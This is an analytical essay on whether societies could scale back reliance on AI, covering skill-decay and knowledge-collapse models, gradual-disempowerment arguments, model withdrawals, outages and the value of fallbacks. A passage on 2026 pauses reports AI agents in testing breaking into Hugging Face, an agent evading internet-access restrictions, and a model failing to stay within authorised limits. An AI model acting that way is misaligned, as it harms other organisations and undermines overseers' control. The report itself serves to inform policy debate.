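The evidence for the model is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each field from a single observed decline, and a model with one adjustable rate can always be made to match one observation. They get a rate of 2 percent a week from the Polish study. If experienced doctors kept forgetting at that rate, they would find adenomas in only about 10 percent of patients after a year. For pilots, they take a figure of 38 percent who failed basic tasks and treat it as if the average pilot had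 lost 38 percent of their skill. They attribute the figure to Casner and Schooler, but the article they cite is about what pilots think about while automation is flying.

Park and colleagues' main test uses maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their model explains about 95 percent of the variation with three adjustable numbers. But hardly any of these students had AI for most of that time, so the model uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Many other things changed as people went online, including school curricula, immigration and how teenagers spent their evenings, and the pandemic came just before the last round of tests. Scores fell in Finland and Sweden, where most people were online early, and rose a little in Indonesia and Turkey, where schooling was also expanding. The average score in rich countries fell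 by only 5.6 percent, less than the model would predict, but Park and colleagues count this as support too, arguing that simpler tools are safe. They acknowledge that the data can't establish a cause, and that the threshold is a hypothesis and nobody has observed one.

They also estimate K for real systems by comparing exam and benchmark scores with those of human experts. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.86, or 0.83 on a less generous reading of its bar exam result. The three later models in their table all score at least 0.94. By this estimate, the world crossed the threshold more than three years ago. If a step in the simulation is a week, average skill should be close to its final level by now, which nobody has reported, but if a step is a month, society is less than a quarter of the way through. Until someone fixes the length of a step, no observation can refute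 the prediction. Exam scores are also a poor guide to how much work people will delegate, since a hospital might not let an AI treat patients even if it has passed a medical exam.

### A model in which shared knowledge collapses

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes another way to lose the ability to work without AI, in which nobody has to forget anything. A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of the patient. Investigating a difficult case teaches the doctor about the patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor's reward is the patient's recovery, and the doctor doesn't take the addition to medical knowledge into account because it mostly benefits other people.

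Suppose an AI gives accurate advice about each patient. Doctors sensibly investigate cases less, and their patients do better at first. But fewer discoveries reach the rest of the profession, while new diseases and treatments make old knowledge out of date. Details about a particular patient are less useful to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease, so doctors gain even less from investigating cases and do it less.

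In the model, X measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, N is the new knowledge that people's efforts add in a year, and s is how quickly the world changes:

next year's X = 1 ÷ (s + 1 ÷ (X + N))

If s is 0.2 and X is 1, people have to add 0.25 a year to keep X at 1. Adding 0.5 raises X to 1.15, and adding only 0.1 lowers it to 0.90.

Whether a decline ends in collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. When X is already small, halving it cuts the new knowledge needed for upkeep to a quarter of its previous level and the reward for effort to about 71 percent. If effort has an elasticity of 4, meaning that its percentage change is about four times that of the reward, it also falls to a quarter, which is just enough for upkeep. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge collapses.

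When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI advice leaves the community with less general knowledge, but at any given accuracy that knowledge settles at the same positive level wherever it starts. When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can settle at either a high level or zero, and once the AI is accurate enough, it can only settle at zero. In both cases, under a mild further condition, people's long-run welfare peaks at a limited level of AI accuracy and then falls.

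An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, since a 10 percent cut in the reward would have to reduce effort by more than a third. Nobody has measured the elasticity for these kinds of work. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that requirements such as minimum years of medical training make effort less responsive. The model also leaves out researchers and teachers whose job is to produce general knowledge. A society that pays them has another source of general knowledge, even if practising doctors stop contributing.

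In its basic form, the model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge and that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without such knowledge. But a patient can benefit from the right drug even when neither patient nor doctor knows why it works. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting AI produce some general knowledge, as it can in games or mathematical proofs, where a computer can check the answer. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. If people can't use that knowledge without the AI, this would protect a society that keeps its AI more than one that wants to give it up.

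They describe their analysis as purely theoretical, though they cite some evidence. Since ChatGPT appeared, programmers have posted less on Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's questions. This decline fits the mechanism, but a website can lose many repetitive questions without losing much knowledge.

### Practising without AI

The obvious remedy is to make people do some of the work themselves. Park and colleagues note that the United States Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly manually more often, and they simulated a similar rule for AI with K = 0.9.

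| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that the 20 percent rule, roughly one day a week, preserves 92 percent more skill than no rule. But the simulated people start with a skill level of about 0.8 and lose more than 60 percent of it even with this rule. Only the 40 percent rule keeps their skill above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for resilience.

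The Polish study raises doubts about this remedy, because the doctors there did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas. Either regular practice protects skill less well than the model implies, or something other than lost skill caused the fall. In the second case, the study shouldn't have been used to set the model's forgetting rate.

An average can also hide what matters most for a retreat, which is whether anyone can still do the job properly. In the simulation, AI can take on about 70 percent of people's tasks. Suppose 100 people delegate as much as they are allowed to. One employer makes everyone do a fifth of the AI's tasks by hand, while another keeps 20 people off AI altogether and lets the other 80 use it freely. The skill equation eventually gives:

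| Policy | Skill of each person | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone practises a little | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 20 people never use AI | 1 for those 20, about 0.02 for the rest | 0.22 |

The first policy has the better average, but nobody at that employer is good at the work. The second employer has 20 experts who could run a reduced service and teach the others. The equation leaves out teaching, so it probably understates the advantage of keeping experts. They could also add to shared knowledge if they kept investigating hard cases and published what they found.

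Acemoglu and colleagues consider a stronger measure for a community at risk of collapse. A regulator would withhold AI advice until people had rebuilt their general knowledge, then allow it again up to the level of accuracy that is best in the long run. In the model, this temporary retreat from AI works only if enough knowledge is left at the start. Below a certain stock, people have too little to build on for their efforts to be worthwhile, and knowledge keeps shrinking even without AI. A regulator would therefore need some way to measure the loss, and would have to act before it was far advanced.

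For a single institution, the measurement is fairly simple. Every year, the hospital could give its pharmacists old prescriptions with known errors and have them find the errors without AI. Their everyday results wouldn't show whether they had kept the skill because, as Yao argues about programmers, people with very different skills can produce the same work with AI's help.

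## The argument that dependence on AI removes the choice to scale back

Several writers think societies will come to depend on AI so heavily that people keep the right to scale back but can no longer use that right. A hospital, for example, still has the legal right to switch off the AI that checks its prescriptions, but it can't safely do so if its pharmacists can no longer check them unaided. People worried about this kind of dependence on technology long before computers existed.

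### Butler's letter and Winner's sleepwalkers

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the sheep farmer and future novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines evolve. People keep and improve the useful ones, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Butler predicted that machines would eventually surpass people and keep them, quite kindly, much as people keep horses and dogs. He therefore called, with some irony, for the immediate destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done" and that people were already slaves.

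Butler moves too quickly from dependence to slavery. People couldn't close every farm either, but that doesn't mean farms control them. His test also considers only whether a society could give up all its machines at once. A society that couldn't do that might still be able to give up any single machine. He points out that machines need people to build, fuel and repair them, which leaves people with some power until machines can reproduce. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that did go back, though with appalling loss of life. Its people destroyed every machine less than 271 years old, and by local accounts, a civil war over machines halved the population.

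Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, blames people's habits rather than the evolution of machines. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he calls technology a "license to forget". People want the light to come on without having to think about the power station. Winner acknowledges that this has mostly served them well, but says they also lose track of what they depend on and become passive about it. He compares technologies to laws, because both settle how people live, and complains that hardly anyone debates a technology as they would a law. He calls this sleepwalking rather than determinism, which implies that people could have chosen differently if they had been paying attention.

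Winner also describes "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. A hospital might begin by using AI to find dangerous prescriptions and end up defining a dangerous prescription as one the AI flags. Its managers would then have no independent standard for judging how well the hospital could do without the AI.

Later in the book, Winner proposes that people disconnect important technologies for a while to find out how much they depend on them. Nobody has tried this with AI on a large scale, but bans, outages and pauses have sometimes had a similar effect.

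### The argument in five steps

The modern argument runs as follows:

1. Each use of AI benefits whoever adopts it.
2. People reorganise their work around it.
3. Withdrawing it therefore gets more expensive over time.
4. Rivals and investors punish whoever withdraws first.
5. So the legal right to stop outlasts the practical ability to stop.

Dependence on AI could remove the choice to scale back if scaling back gets harder or if rivals would take advantage of it. A public hospital with no competitors could be stuck because its experienced pharmacists have retired. A software firm whose programmers work well without AI could be stuck because faster firms would take its customers. Training would help the hospital but not the firm, whose programmers already have the skills they need.

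"Practical ability" can also mean two things. Going back may be impossible for now, or it may be possible at a price that nobody in charge will pay. An opinion piece in Common Dreams doesn't distinguish between these when it warns that once AI has taken over a system such as a water treatment plant and the human experts have gone, "it will be difficult or impossible to go back". The difference is important in an emergency, because a water company that refuses to pay for manual operation this year may well pay when its customers fall ill, but it can't hire an experienced operator in time if there are none left.

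Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the argument more carefully. They point out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access it needs to stop a system, yet find stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. In their account, whether people can intervene depends on six things:

- whether they can locate the process;
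- whether they can see what it is doing;
- whether someone has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts;
- how much else depends on the system;
- whether an independent fallback exists.

They don't say how to measure these or how much each one matters. They say the outcome isn't inevitable, because organisations can limit the damage from an interruption by keeping fallback systems, skilled people and tested procedures.

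*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and co-authors, gives a political reason why retreat might get harder. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some governments with large oil revenues ignore their citizens. Voters who decided to stop using AI then couldn't get their government to act, unlike the hospital's managers, who can't carry out their own decision.

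The oil comparison also suggests a limit to this argument. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. If AI has similar effects, much will depend on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives.

### How rivals could keep everyone delegating

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, examines how competition could draw in people who would rather check an AI's work. The paper adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The benefit to each person who delegates is:

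benefit = P(n) ÷ C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort they put in, and r is what each of them gains from every person who works the same way. Arthur treated a technology's own merits as fixed, but Hila lets P fall as more people delegate, because errors spread and people get worse at spotting them. According to the paper's text, quality may rise at first and falls only beyond some threshold, but in the formula it falls from the beginning. If the text is right, good early results would not guarantee good later ones.

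The equation covers only delegation, but whether anyone would go back to checking also depends on the benefit from checking. Suppose there are 100 people, and delegating takes one unit of effort. The quality of delegated work falls steadily from 16 to 8 as delegation spreads to everyone. Checking takes two units of effort and always gives a quality of 20, or 10 per unit of effort. Each person also gains 0.05 for every person who works the same way.

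| People who delegate | Benefit from delegating | Benefit from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 for the first to start | 15 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 13 | 10 for the first to go back |

Each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do, but when everyone delegates, each ends up with 13 instead of the original 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila expects it to happen if nobody sets rules or standards. Responsible users stop checking because they can't compete with people who don't check.

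The result depends heavily on r, the amount each person gains from every other person working the same way. If r were only 0.01, delegating would bring each person 9 once everyone did it, and going back to checking alone would bring 10. People would return to checking until only about 83 were still delegating. Falling quality gives people a reason to return to checking, and only the pressure to work as others do keeps them delegating. That pressure may be slight in an office where nobody minds how a colleague produces a report.

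Hila's equation also leaves out most of the third step, that withdrawal gets harder. Hila mentions that people may lose their ability to evaluate results, but the equation includes this only as lower quality in delegated work. The same loss should also make checking less productive. If it halved the quality of checked work from 20 to 10, the first person to go back to checking would get only about 5.

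The paper is theoretical and does not estimate r for any real job. Hila also describes two better outcomes. In one, a minority keeps checking. In the other, institutions impose rules such as audits and requirements to show where information came from. A professional body that struck off pharmacists for approving unchecked prescriptions would change the figures in the table considerably.

### Whether people would resist

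In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. Jedlička mainly criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. According to Jedlička, each change in these scenarios reinforces the next, and society declines without serious opposition.

History suggests that people push back against new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, which makes a permanent worldwide loss of control less likely. A forecast of disaster can also turn out wrong because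 it alarms people enough to act. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough comes.

Resistance to AI will help only if it comes while people can still step back without losing too much. The British government sent thousands of troops against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills went on mechanising. The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, found that the machines did not return on the same scale. But labour was plentiful in southern England, so the machines had saved farmers little, and farmers lost little by giving them up. Resistance would be less likely to succeed against AI that saved its users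 a great deal.

Some of Jedlička's own points also support the argument. Workers and companies that earn their living from AI may form what Jedlička calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend it, which would make scaling back harder as adoption grows. Countries that adopt AI slowly may preserve skills that others lose, but they face competition from faster adopters. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenarios could play out for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The critique gives good reason to doubt that people will drift into dependence, but it doesn't establish that they would object in time.

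### Three ways to scale back

Scaling back can mean halting development of new AI, withdrawing a particular model, or removing AI from a function such as checking prescriptions. The argument is much stronger for some of these than for others.

| Step in the argument | Halting development | Withdrawing one model | Removing AI from a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each use pays | Users lose only future benefits | Users lose only its advantage over the next best model | Often true, but not always |
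| People reorganise work around it | Not around a model that doesn't exist yet | Somewhat | Yes, over several years |
| Withdrawal gets more expensive | Mainly for developers and their lenders | Slowly, if good substitutes exist | Yes, where skills take years to learn |
| Rivals and investors punish it | Probably, if the halt is long | The developer suffers more than its users | Depends on competition and budgets |
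| The right to stop outlasts the ability | Possible through rivalry | Unlikely, unless the substitutes fail too | Most plausible here |

### Halting development

Halting the development of new AI models takes nothing away from people who already use AI, because they keep the existing models and nobody has yet retired because of models that haven't been built. In this respect, a halt resembles the cancellation of the particle accelerator, which Tainter treats as a problem left unsolved. Developers have the most to lose, since they may fall behind their rivals and, as Common Dreams points out, have borrowed billions of dollars.

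AI companies briefly halted some of their work several times in 2026 despite their rivalry. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

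These companies stopped while their competitors were free to carry on. They may have judged that continuing was also bad for business, since customers and investors have little reason to like a company whose agents attack other firms. The fourth step relies on the assumption that only caution puts a company at a disadvantage in the market, but recklessness can too.

Short pauses are still weak evidence about long ones. A developer might recover the ground it loses to rivals in a two-week pause, but after two years it may have no customers or researchers to come back to. OpenAI also said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so its pause did not test whether a company could give up developing AI. A long halt would probably require an agreement that rivals could check and enforce, as with the ban on CFCs. Dependence on AI isn't the main obstacle to such an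 agreement, although companies and governments that rely on AI may be less willing to sign.

### Withdrawing one model

Someone who loses one AI model can usually switch to another, so the loss is only the difference between them, but users may still object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many people complained that they missed its warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

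Jedlička predicts that people will form bonds with AI systems and defend them, and the complaints of August 2025 fit that prediction. But the attachment faded for most people within six months, or at least didn't stop them from using something newer. This looks mostly like habit rather than a true ratchet, in the sense distinguished earlier.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy. OpenAI blocked the whole service in Italy until 28 April, when it had added privacy information and age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe before and after the block. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 people, output among the Italian programmers fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also started using tools that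 hide a user's location, so some were still using ChatGPT despite the block.

In a later version of the study, expanded to more than 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The early finding that output halved therefore doesn't look like a reliable measure of dependence. Neither version suggests that the ban left Italian programmers helpless, but ChatGPT had existed for only four months, so few people had reorganised their work around it or forgotten how to manage without it.

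Investors may have been more worried. The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors estimated that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9 percent lower during the ban than less exposed ones. This somewhat supports the claim that investors punish companies for withdrawing, although these companies hadn't chosen to withdraw. The effect also seems surprisingly large, since few firms could have built such a new product into their operations.

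Switching models is less useful when they fail together. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records an outage of an hour and 18 minutes. Anthropic reported errors in five named Claude models and others, so a customer who switched from one Claude model to another would probably have had the same trouble. Ten days earlier, Claude had two outages in one day, one lasting two hours and the other about two and a half, according to the times given in Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*.

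Customers could in principle have turned to ChatGPT during those outages, but Microsoft 365, which provides email, calendars and shared documents to many offices, was also having problems. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reports that this disrupted the links to Microsoft's services from both Claude and ChatGPT, so an office that used AI to sort its email might have found that neither worked properly. A year earlier, on 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, had made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for several hours. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this kind of problem, in which seemingly separate safeguards fail together because they rely on the same supplier.

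Outages of a few hours are weak evidence of how much disruption a lasting withdrawal of AI would cause. According to Mint, Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, had 2,895 reports about Claude at one point on 13 November, compared with a normal level of two. Those reports don't measure how much work stopped. Most work can wait two hours, and people who expect a service to return have no reason to rehire anyone or look up how the work was done before. A government that permanently withdrew a dangerous model would need to know what the model's users could do after a month without it.

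Withdrawing one model therefore looks feasible, provided its substitutes run on different infrastructure and don't share the fault that prompted the switch. But switching models doesn't reduce dependence on AI. A hospital that replaces one AI prescription checker with another still has no pharmacists who can check prescriptions themselves.

### Removing AI from a function

Some companies have already taken work back from AI. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had focused too much on cutting costs and that quality had suffered, and the company began hiring people again. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled plans to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, and acknowledged that it had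 been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary.

In both cases the first step of the argument failed, because the AI turned out to be worth less than managers had expected. Both companies could still scale back, though they did so only partially, and Klarna's AI assistant continued to handle most conversations. Scaling back was easier partly because people can learn customer service in weeks and many already know how to do it. Pharmacists in Britain need at least five years of education and training, so a hospital that wanted pharmacists again after its own had left would have to hire from other hospitals or wait for new ones to qualify.

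How well people cope when a system suddenly fails depends on the kind of task as much as on how long it takes to learn. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI did not cause the failure, but airlines suddenly had to work without some of their systems. Some wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines had far more trouble assigning crews to flights, because its scheduling system could not keep up with the changes, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

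Going back to manual work tends to be easier when each task can be done separately. A clerk can write out one boarding pass without knowing about the others, so extra staff can speed up the work almost in proportion to their number. Assigning a pilot requires knowing where the other pilots and aircraft are, how long each crew has worked, and which flights have already been cancelled, so adding staff also adds to the coordination they need. The same should apply to AI. A hospital that had used AI for both tasks could probably go back to checking prescriptions by hand more easily than to coordinating its beds, operating theatres and staff together.

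Managers also have to find the AI before they can remove it. Common Dreams cites a survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which 26 percent of organisations using AI agents said they couldn't detect unauthorised ones. If staff at the hospital have quietly started using chatbots to write discharge notes, switching off the official system won't remove those chatbots. It may encourage staff to use them more, just as the ban in Italy led people to use location-hiding tools more.

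Budget cuts can remove the choice to scale back, much as competition can. Suppose a health ministry sees that AI has replaced ten of a hospital's pharmacists and cuts the hospital's funding by their salaries. The hospital has no rivals, but it can no longer afford to rehire the pharmacists. Its managers still have the legal right to switch off the AI, but their practical ability to do so depends on the ministry restoring the money, which it may by then have promised to someone else.

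Each step of the argument is plausible for a coordinating function that takes years to learn and whose budget has already been cut by what AI saved. The worked example leads to the same conclusion, since a society that expands while AI is cheap can't sustain its own complexity after losing it. But nobody has yet reported a case in which an institution decided to stop using AI for an important function, tried seriously, and found that it couldn't. The best evidence so far comes from related cases such as Delta's and from the mixed findings on lost skill.

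### How far dependence has gone

Such a case may be missing because most organisations haven't used AI for long enough, or heavily enough, to be unable to scale back. In July 2026 about 22 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18 percent on the same question eight months earlier. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms.

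That figure is reassuring about the economy as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much any one firm depends on AI. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements counts the same as a bank that has handed its fraud checks over to AI, and a firm with five employees counts the same as one with 50,000. A country could therefore have a low adoption rate and still be very dependent on AI if the few users included its main bank, its largest hospital group and the company that runs its electricity grid.

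Inside a firm, dependence can deepen quickly. At the software company described earlier, AI came to review most code changes in a little over two years, while the share reviewed by a person fell to about two-thirds. People still reviewed enough changes that the company could probably have gone back to relying on them, though more slowly. If the human share kept falling by about 9 points a year, it would drop below half in about two more years. That decline wouldn't change the adoption figure, because the Census Bureau would already have counted the company as a user.

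An organization can stop using AI more easily if others in its field never adopted it. A hospital that wants to stop using AI to check prescriptions can hire pharmacists from hospitals that never started, and copy their procedures. This works as long as such hospitals exist and only a few others want their staff. If nearly every hospital adopts the same AI and a flaw then forces them all to stop at the same time, they will compete for the same pharmacists, and the experienced ones may have retired years before.

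## Whether losing the way back is a harm, and what keeping it costs

Before anyone farmed, the world supported perhaps a few million foragers. It now has more than eight billion people, and most of them would starve if farming stopped. Few people consider it a harm that humanity can no longer go back to foraging. If people come to depend on AI in the same way and live better for it, anyone who calls that dependence a harm has to explain what they have lost besides an option they didn't want.

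A way back need not restore how things were before. People can't give up farming, but they can give up a crop, a pesticide or a system of land ownership, and they often have. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still be able to make the decisions that matter, replace the system or revise the arrangement. A hospital that can never return to its old routines has lost little if it can get its prescriptions checked in another acceptable way.

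### What the farming comparison leaves out

Farming may have left people worse off for thousands of years. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and in 1987 the scientist Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. By the time anyone could have noticed, there were too many people to feed by foraging. Their distant descendants did benefit, thanks to inventions that no early farmer could have foreseen. An irreversible change can therefore turn out well, but too late to help the people who live through its first few centuries.

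Later generations also have a claim, because they live with choices they did not make. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the living owe something for the improvements the dead have left them. Dependence on AI would be harder to undo than an old law, because a parliament can let a law expire but can't bring back retired pharmacists. But Madison's point still holds, because people who inherit a hospital that makes fewer drug errors have gained something, and every generation closes off some choices for the next. Later generations have a much stronger complaint if they find a serious fault they can't afford to repair and their predecessors could have cheaply kept the means to repair it.

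The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a problem for complaints like this. Most people alive today would never have been born without farming, so it is hard to say farming made them worse off. The same may be true of people born into a society that depends on AI. But someone can be glad to exist and still object to a fault that others could have avoided.

It also matters who made the choice. A patient who agrees to an operation gives up some options willingly, but a patient whose hospital has laid off its pharmacists was probably never asked. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argues in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of an essay discussed below, that in a democracy it isn't AI companies' role to decide how society should respond to AI. Consent can't be the whole answer, since hardly anyone voted on electricity either, and a vote to adopt AI this year would also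 bind people who are now too young to vote. A fair decision gives people less reason to feel wronged, but they would suffer just as much if it went badly.

### What an exit is worth

Economists can estimate the value of keeping an option open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper and Claude Henry in another studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a wild area. They showed that someone who considers only the average expected result will commit too readily, by ignoring the chance to use information that arrives later.

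Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to hand its drug checks over to AI for two periods. The AI has a hidden flaw with probability 0.2, in which case the hospital loses 20 a period. Otherwise, the hospital gains 10 a period. After the first period, the hospital will learn whether the AI has the flaw.

| Outcome | Probability | Total without an exit | Total with a free exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI works well | 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
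| AI has the flaw | 0.2 | –40 | –20 |
| Expected total | | 8 | 12 |

The hospital should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 for a fallback, a working way to check prescriptions without the AI. The fallback would save it 20 in the second period, and there is a 0.2 chance that it would be needed. If switching to the fallback cost 10 at the time, having it would be worth only 2, and if switching cost 20, it would be worth nothing. If the hospital planned to use the AI for ten periods and switching cost nothing, the fallback would be worth 36, because the flaw would otherwise do harm in each of the nine periods after the first.

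The exit loses its value if the hospital learns nothing, because after the first period it would still expect to gain 4 from the second and would carry on with or without an exit. The exit also has no value if the hospital would never use it, which is probably why few people regret losing the way back to foraging. More worryingly, managers might refuse to believe bad news. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that fisheries tend to be overfished because political pressure favours optimistic readings of uncertain evidence. A hospital that has saved a lot of money with AI might likewise put a rise in drug errors down to chance. It could protect itself by deciding in advance what error rate would make it switch to the fallback.

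An exit can also be a reason to adopt AI. If the chance of a flaw were 0.4, the hospital would expect to lose 4 over the two periods if it had no exit and to gain 4 if it had one. People who want hospitals to use more AI therefore have good reason to want fallbacks too.

Sometimes waiting is better than either. If another hospital tried the AI first, this one could wait a period and adopt the AI only if it worked. Over three periods, waiting would have an expected value of 16, compared with 12 for adopting the AI at once without an exit. But some hospital has to try it first, and waiting can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies from an error the AI would have caught.

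The example's main weakness is that nobody knows the real probabilities. In the two-period case, a fallback that costs 2 is worth buying if the chance of a flaw is above 10 percent. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the chance of a serious flaw in a hospital's AI is above or below 10 percent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In the example, the hospital can still leave once it knows the truth. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought societies usually can't do this. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In the example, this would mean that the hospital lost the option to leave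 in the first period, before it learned the truth in the second.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could correct later. He did not think better forecasts would solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping a range of technical options available, choosing technologies that still perform acceptably when people make mistakes, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. This might mean that hospitals in a region use different AI suppliers and a few use none. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage much less with these remedies.

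One difficulty with the remedy is that small and varied systems often cost more. Training a leading AI model is so expensive that only a few companies do it, so a health service that insisted on ten independent suppliers might not find them. If it did, it would have to train staff on each system and move patients' records between them.

Others have used the dilemma to argue for strict early control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who wants to manage technologies "upstream", before they become entrenched, and treats his argument as a restatement of Collingridge's. Adam Thierer, who wrote the piece, criticises such proposals and generally favours letting people innovate without asking permission. Early control does have a serious drawback, because regulators who act before they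 understand a technology may block something useful, and nobody will see the benefits they prevented. That objection is weaker against a rule that lets hospitals adopt AI but requires them to keep a fallback.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* disputes how often the dilemma applies. A new technology can do harm in familiar ways, so regulators may understand the danger before they understand the technology. For example, a new factory process may release a pollutant that chemists have studied for decades. Countries cleaned up their cars even though millions of dirty ones were already on the road when they began. Where accidents are rare but disastrous, as in civil aviation, engineers can build in several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to the next.

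The article's caveats make it less reassuring about AI. Catching up later works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible, and for a hospital that has lost its last experienced pharmacist, it may already be irreversible. The article also finds that societies have struggled with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Dependence on AI seems to fit both. Even a safe technology can be hard to give up. The article argues that nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, has a far better safety record than its critics expected, but Germany took two decades to abandon it.

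### Fallbacks people already pay for

The Nordic countries have gone further than most in giving up cash. Swedes now use it for only about one shop purchase in ten. Card and phone payments need working networks, so Nordic governments have begun to protect cash as a backup. Since 2021 Swedish law has required the largest banks to provide places where people can withdraw cash and businesses can deposit it, and in October 2024 Norway strengthened customers' right to pay with cash in shops. Sweden's central bank also set a July 2026 target for letting people buy essentials such as food and medicine by card when the connection is down. The terminal stores an offline payment and sends it later, so someone has to bear the loss if the buyer's account is empty.

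When a power cut stopped many card terminals in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, people with cash could still buy things in shops that stayed open. But cash machines had stopped working too, so cash as a fallback helped mainly people who already had some.

A fallback tends to cost more per use as people use it less. Suppose a country spends 100 million a year on cash machines, guards and vans. Each cash payment costs 1 if people make 100 million of them, but 10 if they make only 10 million, and a bank manager will then see an expensive service that hardly anyone wants. Its value in an emergency hasn't fallen, and may have risen because more people would have no other way to pay. No single bank gets much of that value, which is a good reason for a law that makes all the large banks contribute.

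Something like this has happened to letters in Denmark. Since 2014 Danish authorities have sent most of their mail to a digital mailbox, though residents who can't use it may apply for an exemption. The national postal company delivered about 1.4 billion letters in 2000 and 110 million in 2024. It charged 29 kroner (almost €4) for a standard letter, partly because letters had lost a tax exemption, and it stopped delivering them at the end of 2025. A private company now delivers letters, so Danes still have a paper alternative, but it depends on a service that most of them no longer pay for. In France, the highest administrative court ruled in 2022 that the state could require foreigners to apply online for certain residence permits only if it helped those who had difficulty and offered another way to apply when that help failed.

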